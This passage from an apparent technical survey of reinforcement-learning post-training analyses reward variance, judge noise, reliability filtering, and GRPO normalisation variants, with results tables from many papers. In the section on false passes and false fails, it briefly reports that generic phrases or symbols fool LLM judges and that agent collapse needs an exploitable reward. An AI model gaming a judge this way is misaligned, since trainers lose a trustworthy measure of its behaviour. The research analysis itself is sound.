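The reward models in the experiments by Razin and colleagues always give the same answer the same score, so all of their variance comes from differences between responses. The HealthBench variances can also include judge noise, and Lan and colleagues don't report scoring the same response repeatedly, which would separate this noise from real differences between responses. A variance of 0.20 is close to the maximum of 0.25 for a score between 0 and 1, but an inconsistent judge could have produced much of it.

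*ARIA* (2025), a method for training language agents, benefits from lower variance. Agents can phrase an action in so many ways that most actions appear only once in the data, each with a single 0/1 outcome. *ARIA* groups actions with similar meanings and gives each group a shared reward, which reduced the variance in all four test tasks and improved learning. A single outcome depends partly on luck, so averaging over similar actions can remove the luck while preserving the differences between groups. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only repeatable differences between answers.

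When the remaining variance is mostly noise, rescaling it can harm training. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes groups with nearly identical rewards, in which GRPO inflated a sampling variance of about 0.00001 to 1. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that the same amplification causes image models to optimize for tiny gains in score while their pictures get worse.

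Developers can measure both parts of the variance before training. *Thomson* (2026) scores a fixed set of answers several times and compares the variance between answers with the variance between repeated scores of the same answer. It uses the ratio to choose the judge, its prompt, its reasoning effort and the number of checks per call. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates the noise in each reward during training, subtracts the average noise from the group's variance and gives unreliable rewards less weight.

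### How reliable is an average of repeated verdicts?

*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a method from Tencent, applies the split between contrast and noise to every check. Let φ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same check and the same answer, measured across the answers to one prompt. If the check passes with average probability p, the response contrast is p(1 − p)φ and the judge noise is p(1 − p)(1 − φ). Averaging J independent verdicts divides only the noise by J:

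Var(average verdict) = p(1 − p)[φ + (1 − φ)/J]

This has the same form as the variance of K correlated checks, but here the floor that averaging can't remove is the signal. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that comes from contrast:

reliability = φ / [φ + (1 − φ)/J] = Jφ / [1 + (J − 1)φ]

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it is longer.

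| Verdicts per answer | φ = 0.05 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

If a check has φ = 0.2 and passes half the time, one verdict has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.05 is contrast. Averaging five verdicts lowers the variance to 0.09 but leaves the contrast at 0.05, so reliability rises from 0.20 to 0.56. The averaged reward has almost two thirds less variance, yet it is a better guide to which answers the judge prefers.

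Verdicts can agree often even when they are unreliable. If a check passes 95% of the time and φ is 0.2, two verdicts on the same answer agree 92% of the time, but two random verdicts with the same pass rate would agree 90.5% of the time. Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on each sampled answer and check, and therefore also report chance-corrected measures of agreement.

Reliability (φ) depends on the answers as well as the judge. Suppose the model's answers become more alike during training while the judge noise on a check stays at 0.05. If the contrast falls from 0.05 to 0.0125, φ falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

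### Filtering out unreliable checks

To estimate φ, Yin and colleagues assume that the pass probabilities of different answers follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The number of passes among an answer's J verdicts then follows a Beta–Binomial distribution, with variance

Jp(1 − p)[1 + (J − 1)φ]

With five verdicts and p = 0.5, this variance is 1.25 if the judge ignores the answers (φ = 0). It rises to 6.25 if the judge is perfectly consistent (φ = 1), because every answer then gets either no passes or five. With one verdict, the term containing φ disappears, which is why we can't use single verdicts to tell the consistent judge from the random one in the earlier example.

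A group of 16 answers gives only a rough estimate of φ, so the method starts from a prior distribution that favours low values of φ, updates it with the pass counts, and calculates the probability that reliability is at least one half. Reliability of one half or more means that the contrast is at least as large as the noise left after averaging. With five verdicts, this requires φ to be at least 1/6. If the probability is below 0.55, the method drops the check from the whole group's reward, unless the check is worth at least eight points or there is too little evidence to assess it. The remaining checks keep their relative weights.

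The filter's effect depends heavily on the threshold. The prior probability is (5/6)⁴, or 0.48, so a threshold of 0.55 requires some positive evidence of reliability. When Yin and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.40, the filter dropped fewer than 2% of checks and improved scores by at most 0.6 points. At 0.70, it dropped 26% of the HealthBench checks and did worse than no filter, presumably because it discarded many useful checks.

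### Results of the filter

The main experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, trained with groups of 16 answers and five verdicts per check. The table gives average scores on five test sets covering health, finance, law and other professional work. The POW3R method gives more weight to checks whose verdicts differ between answers.

| Training reward | 4B model | 30B model |
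|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all checks | 30.6 | 43.9 |
| One category at a time | 31.3 | 44.6 |
| POW3R | 32.1 | 45.6 |
| *RAR²* | 33.7 | 47.5 |

The filter gained 3.1 and 3.7 points over plain averaging. Plain averaging also used five verdicts per check, so extra judging doesn't explain the difference. Dropping the same share of checks at random did worse than dropping none. Training on one category at a time gained about 0.7 points here, less than Lan and colleagues found.

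More than 40% of the HealthBench checks were unstable during training, meaning roughly that the judge's five verdicts differed on more than a quarter of the answers. Many of these checks stayed in the reward because a noisy check passes the filter if its contrast is large enough.

Final scores stopped improving at five verdicts. Using seven required 40% more judge calls and changed the scores by at most 0.54 points, lowering them in three of four cases. The filter added less than 3% to training time compared with a baseline that already used five verdicts. Going from one verdict to five requires five times as many judge calls, although they can run in parallel.

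Human experts also compared the 4B models' answers without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the filtered model's answer on 72 of 100 health questions and the other model's on 9, with ties on the rest. On finance and law questions, the count was 79 to 18. These comparisons are stronger evidence for the filter than the checklist scores, because they don't depend on the judge.

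Yin and colleagues also report that on finance and law tasks, the share of verdicts that experts said wrongly passed or failed a check fell from 27.8% to 1.8% with the filter. Filtering alone can't explain this improvement, because the filter dropped only about 15% of the verdicts in that sample. Even if all of those had been wrong, wrong verdicts making up about 13% of the original sample would remain, unless the remaining verdicts or the experts' labels had also changed.

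### Why not make the judge deterministic?

A language model normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities. A developer can remove this source of randomness from a judge model's verdicts by making it always choose the most probable word. Yin and colleagues found that this made the judge steadier but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with random sampling at high reasoning effort.

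Repeatable mistakes count as response contrast, so they don't lower the measured reliability. Suppose two answers are almost equally good, and a sampling judge passes one 55% of the time and the other 45%. A deterministic judge that always returns the more likely verdict gives them rewards of 1 and 0. This removes the noise but turns a tiny difference between the answers into the largest possible difference in reward.

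A better judge can reduce the noise without this problem, though some noise may remain. Yin and colleagues had three models grade the same 100 answers four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave 76 of the answers the same total score every time, compared with 62 for Claude Opus 5 and 40 for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash.

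## What does group normalisation do with noisy rewards?

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives every group with unequal rewards the same total weight, whether its answers differ in quality or only in how the judge happened to score them. This can undo the benefit of averaging checks. On a prompt where every answer fails, averaging five checks cuts the reward's noise variance to a fifth, but GRPO scales the noise back up, and more groups produce a meaningless update than with a pass/fail reward. Dropping the division avoids this, although it doesn't always give better results in experiments with pass/fail rewards.

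### Why rescaling a reward changes nothing

Suppose a developer replaces every reward R in a group with aR + c, where a is positive. The group mean becomes a × mean + c and the standard deviation (SD) becomes a × SD, so the advantage is

(aRᵢ + c − a × mean − c) / (a × SD) = (Rᵢ − mean) / SD

Group normalisation subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the result. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trains on random subsets of a checklist, relies on this when it ignores the total weight of the checks. The total weight does matter in Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a sum of twenty verdicts can give updates up to four times as large as a sum of five.

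Now write each reward as the answer's quality f plus an error e. If C is the variance of quality within the group and N is the variance of the error, the reward's variance is about C + N, and the advantage splits into two parts:

Aᵢ = (fᵢ − mean f) / √(C + N) + (eᵢ − mean e) / √(C + N)

The squared advantages in a group average exactly 1 unless all the rewards are equal. Roughly C/(C + N) of that average comes from quality and N/(C + N) from error. These shares depend only on the ratio of C to N, so shrinking both by the same factor leaves them unchanged. As the answers become more alike, C approaches zero and nearly all of the average comes from error.

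Suppose a reward model scores four equally good bakery pages 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79. The standard deviation is 0.007, and the GRPO advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would give the same advantages. In Dr. GRPO, the first page's advantage is 0.01 with the first set of scores and 0.5 with the second.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation, the noise in a prompt's gradient estimate is at least proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance. If the reward variance includes the noise, this ratio can't exceed 1, so the division doesn't make the noise grow without limit, but the noise stays at full strength while the signal disappears.

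### Training with and without the division

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same split to argue that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight answers per group and a graded score for each answer from a reward model. Their method, DARLING, multiplies this score by a measure of how much the answer differs from the others in its group.

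| Reward and measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score, AlpacaEval win rate | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Quality score, ArenaHard creative writing win rate | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality score, distinct answers | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| DARLING, AlpacaEval win rate | 51.6% | 55.2% |
| DARLING, ArenaHard creative writing win rate | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| DARLING, distinct answers | 3.35 | 5.49 |

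Removing the division improved five of the six results. The quality-score rows are the cleaner comparison, because DARLING's reward for one answer depends on the rest of the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group mean changes the training objective for such rewards.

Even for the quality score, the improvement may not come from less noise. A reward model's errors are repeatable, unlike judge noise. Dropping the division by the group's standard deviation also changes the size of the updates and how much each prompt contributes to them.

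*AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, in pairs of runs that differed only in whether they used the division. The rewards were proper scoring rules, which give the highest average reward to a forecaster who reports the true probability. The division steadily worsened the forecasts' scores, mainly by making the model overconfident, but did not significantly change how often the outcome it rated most likely occurred.

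An example shows how the division can cause overconfidence. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9, a group contains the forecasts 0.85 and 0.95, and the penalty is the squared error. The 0.95 forecast scores better by 0.02 if the event happens and worse by 0.18 if it doesn't. Since 0.9 × 0.02 equals 0.1 × 0.18, the two forecasts score equally on average. But with two forecasts in the group, GRPO turns either gap into advantages of +1 and −1. The 0.95 forecast then gets +1 nine times out of ten, for an average advantage of 0.8.

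### Lone passes and silent groups

Pass/fail rewards don't produce tiny differences. In a group of eight with k passes, the standard deviation is √(k(8 − k))/8, which is 0.33 for one or seven passes and 0.50 for four. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* concludes that dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative scale of groups with both passes and fails by a factor of at most 1.51. This may be why Li and colleagues found that the division had little effect on mathematics with 0/1 rewards, a result they attribute to the absence of noise.

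With K checks of equal weight, two rewards can differ by as little as 1/K. If seven of eight answers satisfy all twenty checks and the eighth misses one, the standard deviation is 0.017. GRPO gives the eighth answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed every check.

A single mistaken pass has the most influence when all the other answers in its group fail. By the earlier formulas, pass/fail advantages depend only on p̂, the fraction of the group that passes. A lone pass among eight answers gets an advantage of √7, or 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. (The lone pass gets 2.47 in software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation.) In an evenly split group, each pass gets 1 and each failure gets −1.

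Bay and Yearick prove that the whole GRPO update for a pass/fail group equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average score functions of the passing and failing answers. Dr. GRPO uses the variance instead of the standard deviation. If that difference is the same, a group of eight with one pass produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group does in GRPO, and 44% as large in Dr. GRPO.

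Bay and Yearick call a group silent when all its rewards are the same. They calculated what share of groups would be silent on Big-Math's 215,608 mathematics problems, using the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B solved each one. With groups of eight, 44% would be silent, and with groups of 64, 17% still would be.

### A prompt that the model cannot answer

Silence is the right outcome when every answer is equally bad. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are hopeless and the judge wrongly passes each one with probability 0.05. The chance that their pass/fail rewards differ is

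1 − 0.95⁸ − 0.05⁸ = 0.34

A judge could also grade the same answers on a checklist of five checks. The answers fail every check, but the judge wrongly passes each check 5% of the time, independently. An answer then gets a reward of zero with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.77. All eight answers get zero in only 13% of groups, and other ties are negligibly rare, so 87% of groups contain a spurious difference in reward.

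| All eight answers fail | Pass/fail reward | Average of five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with a spurious difference | 34% | 87% |
| Noise variance of the reward | 0.0475 | 0.0095 |
| Mean squared advantage, GRPO | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Mean squared advantage, Dr. GRPO | 0.042 | 0.008 |

Averaging the checklist items makes reward errors smaller but more frequent. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so smaller errors produce smaller advantages, and the checklist cuts the mean squared advantage to a fifth of its pass/fail value. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which removes the effect of the errors' size but not of their frequency, so the checklist raises the mean squared advantage by a factor of 2.6.

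The effect on training depends on how the hopeless prompt compares with a useful one. Suppose responses to the useful prompt receive a passing verdict half the time. With the pass/fail reward, the useful prompt's mean squared advantage is about three times the hopeless prompt's in GRPO and more than five times in Dr. GRPO. With five independent checks, the ratio falls to 1.15 in GRPO but stays above five in Dr. GRPO. If the checks on the useful prompt have a correlation of 0.3 because good answers tend to satisfy several of them, the ratio in Dr. GRPO rises to nearly 12. A checklist helps most when the signal is correlated across checks and the noise is independent, but GRPO loses much of that benefit on hopeless prompts because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

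If the verdicts are independent, asking the judge one question five times and averaging the verdicts gives the same figures as five checks. A majority vote, by contrast, passes an answer by mistake only 0.1% of the time, because at least three of the five verdicts must be mistaken passes. Less than 1% of groups then contain a spurious difference. The vote discards information about borderline answers, but it usually gives no training signal when all the answers in a group deserve the same reward. Zhang and Martinez found that repeated verdicts are often far from independent, so a real vote would help less.

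Filtering out groups whose rewards are all equal can't solve this problem. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more prompts to fill the batch. A group with no correct responses gets through this filter only if the judge made a mistake.

If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the text, the spurious updates cancel on average and only make the gradient noisier. Text that reliably fools the judge is more dangerous, because the updates all push in the same direction. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols or generic opening phrases raised the average false-pass rate to 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as judge and 14.6% with GPT-4o. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after training agents with dense rewards and, as a control, with pure noise of matched variance. Every collapse in its experiments required both lasting variance within groups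 and a reward that the agent could exploit.

### How false passes and false fails shrink the signal

Let u be the probability that the judge passes a failing answer, and v the probability that it fails a correct one. The judge's α, the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and failing answers, is then 1 − u − v, and its verdict R averages u + αS, where S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a failing one. Because the score function s averages zero, the constant u drops out of the expected policy gradient:

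E[Rs] = (1 − u − v) E[Ss]

Learning therefore slows as u + v rises, stops when the sum reaches 1 and reverses above 1. Rad and colleagues call this reversal "anti-learning". One language-model judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey had a false-pass rate of 33.6% and a false-fail rate of 16.2% on mathematics problems, so α was 0.50.

GRPO also divides by a standard deviation that includes the errors. If a fraction p of answers are correct, the judge passes a fraction μ = u + αp. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the errors multiply GRPO's gradient by

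w = α √(p(1 − p)) / √(μ(1 − μ))

The table gives this factor for a judge whose error rate is 20% for one kind of error and zero for the other. In Dr. GRPO, the factor would be 0.80 throughout.

| Correct answers | 20% false passes | 20% false fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.89 |

False passes do the most damage on hard prompts, where they outnumber real successes and account for most of the standard deviation. False fails do the most damage on easy prompts, so the more harmful error in a training run depends on the mix of prompts.

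*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added errors to the rewards used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without these errors, GRPO averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks. Over three runs each, it averaged 47.8 with 10% false fails and 46.8 with 10% false passes. Gupta and Joshi likewise reported that false passes did more harm than false fails for code.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested 25 combinations of error rates on programming tasks. The best checkpoint passed 89.2% of unit tests when both rates were 5% and 86.9% when both were 30%, even though α fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Most combinations had only one run, and neither kind of error was consistently more harmful when the two rates were swapped.

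A positive average α can also hide problems on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with test suites that passed some wrong programs. α stayed well above zero, and wrong solutions didn't become more common during training. But in one run, nearly half of the reward that leaked through went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

### Correcting the reward for known errors

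If the error rates are known, subtracting u from the verdict and dividing by α gives a corrected reward that equals S on average:

corrected reward = (R − u) / (1 − u − v)

Rescaling the rewards to correct for the judge's errors has no effect on its own in GRPO, because group normalisation cancels the rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation used in the normalisation. They calculate the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the part they attribute to the judge's errors, and divide by the square root of what remains.

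Qwen3-0.6B was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rewards either contained known artificial errors or came from existing reward models. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

| Source of errors | No correction | Reward only | Reward and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 20% false passes and 10% false fails | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B reward model | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
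| AceMath-7B reward model | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

The full correction gained 2.1 to 2.8 points. Correcting only the reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so the first two columns should differ only by chance and minor numerical effects, but they differ by as much as 3.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues read that drop as evidence that the standard deviation needs correcting too, but by their own invariance argument, it shows how much results vary between runs. The full correction scored higher in all three comparisons, which gives it some support, but none of its gains is large compared with that variation.

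In Dr. GRPO, the corrected reward does have an effect. Llama-3.2-1B improved from 52.5% to 59.2% with AceMath-7B, and from 64.0% to 68.5% with the other reward model. With artificial errors of 10% and 20%, it improved from 59.8% to 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for error-free rewards. Removing noise can't explain why the corrected run beat the error-free one. The improvement more likely comes from larger advantages, because subtracting the group mean cancels u and the correction then multiplies every advantage by 1/α, or about 1.7 for AceMath-7B. This is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Retuning the learning rate and penalty in an uncorrected run would test this explanation.

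The method needs estimates of u and v. To get them, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,500, changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted each reward model's mistakes. AceMath-7B had 2.0% false passes and 39.2% false fails, while the other reward model had 21.6% and 32.4%. With this many problems, their bound guarantees α only to within about 18% for AceMath-7B and 24% for the other. Altered numbers may also be easier or harder to spot than mistakes made by the model being trained, and the rates can change during training. A checklist would need a separate pair of rates for every type of check.

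### Reducing the weight of doubtful groups

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, take the opposite approach. They were concerned with correct final answers that follow from faulty reasoning, and they treat these as errors in the reward. Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that each reward is flipped with the same probability ε in either direction and estimates the true fraction of correct answers as

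t = (p̂ − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

It limits t to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the group's GRPO advantages by

w = (1 − 2ε) √(t(1 − t)) / √(p̂(1 − p̂))

This multiplier is the correlation between the observed and true rewards. Among all multipliers for a group, it gives the smallest expected squared error between the observed and true advantages.

Errors shrink GRPO's gradient by the same factor w, with t and p̂ in place of p and μ. El Mansouri and colleagues in effect divide by w to restore the average update, while S-GRPO, from Shen and colleagues, multiplies by it to limit the noise. With one pass in a group of eight and a flip rate of 10%, S-GRPO lowers the pass's advantage from 2.65 to 1.1, and the correction from El Mansouri and colleagues raises it to about 4.7. Restoring the average update makes sense if training includes enough groups for the errors to cancel, and limiting the noise makes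 sense if a few bad updates can do lasting damage.

If the assumed flip rate is 15%, S-GRPO gives no weight to a lone pass in a group of eight. On the hopeless prompt with 5% false passes, this cuts the share of groups that cause an update from 34% to 6%, because a group now needs at least two false passes. But a prompt that the model truly solves 5% of the time produces the same pattern of rewards, so S-GRPO discards most of those successes too. Judging the lone pass again could distinguish the two cases, provided that the judge doesn't repeat its mistakes.

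GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO when 10% of rewards were flipped at random. When 20% were flipped, GRPO made no meaningful progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. The expected gradient still pointed in the right direction, because a 20% flip rate leaves α at 0.6. El Mansouri and colleagues saw GRPO lose less than three points with 20% false passes and 10% false fails, so GRPO doesn't always stall at comparable error rates.

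When no artificial errors were added, S-GRPO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on four mathematics benchmarks to 49.7, compared with 47.3 for Dr. GRPO and 46.3 for GRPO. Shen and colleagues chose the assumed flip rate rather than measuring it. The model improved quickly at first and then dipped temporarily when they assumed 10%, and improved more slowly but more steadily when they assumed 15%.

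### The bias of small groups

Small groups distort advantages even if the judge is perfect. Suppose a model solves a prompt 5% of the time. A correct answer then has an advantage of 0.95 over the true mean, before dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, the correct answer itself raises the group mean to at least 0.125, so its advantage is at most 0.875. If the model solves a prompt 95% of the time, a correct answer should have an advantage of 0.05, but it gets at least 0.125 in any group of eight that also contains a failure.

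*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that in groups with both passes and failures, this estimate is always too low if the pass rate is below 1/G and always too high if it is above (G − 1)/G. The paper recommends reweighting to compensate. The case for reweighting in Dr. GRPO is weaker than it sounds, because the result leaves out silent groups. Averaged over all groups, the only bias in Dr. GRPO is the constant factor (G − 1)/G derived earlier.

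When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the share of the update lost to small groups depends on the prompt's difficulty. Bay and Yearick calculate that, in a toy model with one parameter, a group of eight gives 93% of the update that an unlimited group would give at a pass rate of 50%, but only 54% at a pass rate of 5%. Reaching 95% takes 11 answers at the 50% pass rate and 69 at the 5% pass rate. This partly offsets the extra weight that GRPO gives to very easy and very hard prompts. On Big-Math, prompts with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of GRPO's total update with unlimited groups and 13.9% of Dr. GRPO's. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% for GRPO and 14.3% for Dr. GRPO.

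### Choosing a normalisation

The evidence for dropping the division by the standard deviation is strongest for graded rewards with small or unreliable differences. Gao and colleagues drop it, as does *AlphaBet*. To check whether a judge's rewards fit this description, *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates the judge's error from variants that preserve the meaning and compares it with the true differences within a group.

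Dividing by the standard deviation can help when rewards are pass/fail. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which had no judge errors, GRPO raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99 in 150 steps, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. GRPO also did better in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments with noisy verdicts. Without error correction, Qwen3-0.6B trained with GRPO reached 76.5% with one reward model and 72.4% with the other, compared with 72.6% and 70.9% with Dr. GRPO.

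One compromise divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that a group with tiny reward differences keeps tiny advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* tested this on film recommendations with a 2-billion-parameter model. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation did better, by 0.7 points of recall with a 0/1 reward and 0.6 points with an averaged reward. However, with a larger model and no control on answer length, using the averaged reward with per-group division made training diverge. *ReCal* (2026) multiplies each group's advantages by its standard deviation relative to the batch average, within fixed limits. If the advantages have already been divided by the group's standard deviation, this gives the same result as dividing by the batch average, except where the limits apply.

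Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, keep the division but cap the advantages. They train small models on the share of constraints an answer satisfies, measured by rule-based checks. They also add a second advantage, which compares each reward with a fixed value of 0.5, so that groups with equal rewards still cause an update. Together with more varied sampling, these changes raised strict success by up to 5.0% over GRPO. However, a fixed comparison value is risky on prompts the model can't solve. It pushes down the probability of every sampled answer, and because no answer is better than another, these pushes cancel on average and leave only noise.

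Developers who drop the division also need to adjust the scale of the updates. *Plan-R1* (2025), a method for planning vehicle movements, points out that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the advantages. If the reward is the average of five independent checks that each pass 80% of the time, the division multiplies the advantages by about 5.6. Without the division, the penalty for drifting from the reference model can overwhelm the reward. To prevent this, *Plan-R1* scales every group by the same constant, so small differences in reward still produce small advantages.

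## What happens when several correlated rewards are normalised together?

When GRPO adds several rewards and normalises the total, it divides by a standard deviation that depends on every pairwise covariance between the rewards. The division cancels a reward's weight in any group where only that reward varies, so a format check weighted 0.05 can affect an update as much as a correctness test weighted 0.60. Normalising each reward separately and then applying the weights preserves them, but it gives a single grading error more influence.

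### The covariances in GRPO's denominator

Let R be the sum of K rewards, with any weights already included in them. As with the checklist average, its variance includes every pairwise covariance, so GRPO divides by

SD(R) = √[Σ Var(R_k) + 2 Σ Cov(R_k, R_l)]

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) interprets the effect of covariance between rewards as a hidden adjustment to the advantage. For an answer at a given distance from the group mean, positive covariance increases the denominator and so shrinks the advantage, while negative covariance does the reverse.

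In a group of eight answers where four pass each of two pass/fail rewards, an answer that passes both always has a total reward one point above the group mean. Its GRPO advantage, however, depends on the correlation between the two rewards.

| Correlation | Answers that pass both | Standard deviation of the total | GRPO advantage for passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
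| 0.5 | 3 | 0.87 | 1.15 |

The squared advantages average 1 in all three groups, so GRPO doesn't necessarily learn less from correlated rewards. A higher correlation puts more answers far from the mean but gives each of them a smaller advantage. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so passing both gives an advantage of 1 in every group, and the total update grows with the correlation.

### Normalising each reward before adding

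Liu, Dong and colleagues, whose *GDPO* method NVIDIA published in January 2026, object that GRPO gives different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Suppose a group has two answers and two pass/fail rewards. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, using G − 1 as the divisor in the variance. Totals of 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, give the same advantages. An answer that beats the other on both rewards therefore gets no more advantage than one that beats it on only one.

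GDPO first normalises each reward k within the group:

zᵢₖ = (Rᵢₖ − mean of reward k) / (standard deviation of reward k)

It then adds the results, optionally with weights, and normalises the sums across the whole batch. This keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards, and some runs failed to converge without it. Before the batch step, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of ±0.71, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41.

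GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction between answers. When three answers get verdicts of 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, the second reward is 1 minus the first, so the normalised rewards cancel and all three advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues suggest, incorrectly, that GDPO would separate these answers.

Dr. GRPO also distinguishes a group with reward totals of 0 and 1 from one with totals of 0 and 2, so Liu and colleagues tested it too. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs on a standard tool-calling benchmark.

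| | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The different reward ranges probably explain the 0%. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so a group whose answers differ only in format still gets full-sized advantages. Without that division, the group's rewards differ by 1, while correctness rewards in other groups can differ by up to 6, so the format reward has little effect on the batch's update.

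### The training collapse with GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward was nearly full in about 100 steps. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall and its longest responses grew sharply, while with GDPO correctness kept rising and the longest responses kept getting shorter.

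Liu and colleagues blame the lost distinctions between reward combinations, but a more specific explanation is possible. Once nearly every answer meets the length limit, the length reward is constant in most groups, where GRPO and GDPO give the same advantages apart from the batch scaling. The methods differ only in the few groups that contain a violation. Suppose that 8 of 16 answers are correct and one of the wrong answers is too long. The overlong answer's advantage is −2.4 in GRPO and −4.9 in GDPO before the batch step, while the other wrong answers get about −0.7 in both. GDPO thus penalises a rare violation about twice as heavily, which fits what happened to the longest responses.

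On the AIME contest problems, the model scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO, so GDPO mostly avoided a loss in accuracy. The share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% to 6.5% with GDPO and to 10.8% with GRPO. On programming tasks with two rewards, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward added for bug-free code, the pass rates were nearly equal, though GDPO's programs had slightly fewer bugs.

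Other groups have found smaller benefits from GDPO. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With four rewards, GDPO reached a training reward of 1.26 out of 2, against 1.12 for GRPO, but GRPO was marginally more accurate on new prompts. GRPO was also slightly more accurate with two rewards. GDPO was more accurate only with three, at 0.446 against 0.397.

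Verma tried a similar method on a search agent with five rewards, including answer quality, grounding in sources and search cost. None of the four versions beat a single combined reward, although one crashed and another ran out of memory. Verma attributes the result to correlated rewards producing contradictory updates when normalised separately. This is plausible for quality and cost, because thorough searches cost more and separate normalisation makes the cost reward as strong as the quality reward. It can't be right for positively correlated rewards, which reinforce each other in the sum. Verma's book gives few measurements, so the experiment is weak evidence.

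### When a small reward takes over

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, from July 2026, shows how much damage a small reward can do when it is the only one that varies. Its agents trained on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with up to 50 steps. Success earned 10 points. At each step, the agents also earned a reward if they predicted their next observation better than they had predicted the previous one. With the usual weight of 0.1, these rewards could change an episode's total by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

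When every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same success reward. If only the prediction reward varies, its weight scales all the reward differences in the group equally, and GRPO cancels this scaling when it divides by the group's standard deviation. In practice the cancellation is approximate, because the agents also received a small penalty for invalid actions, and it holds only while the prediction reward varies much more than the penalty does.

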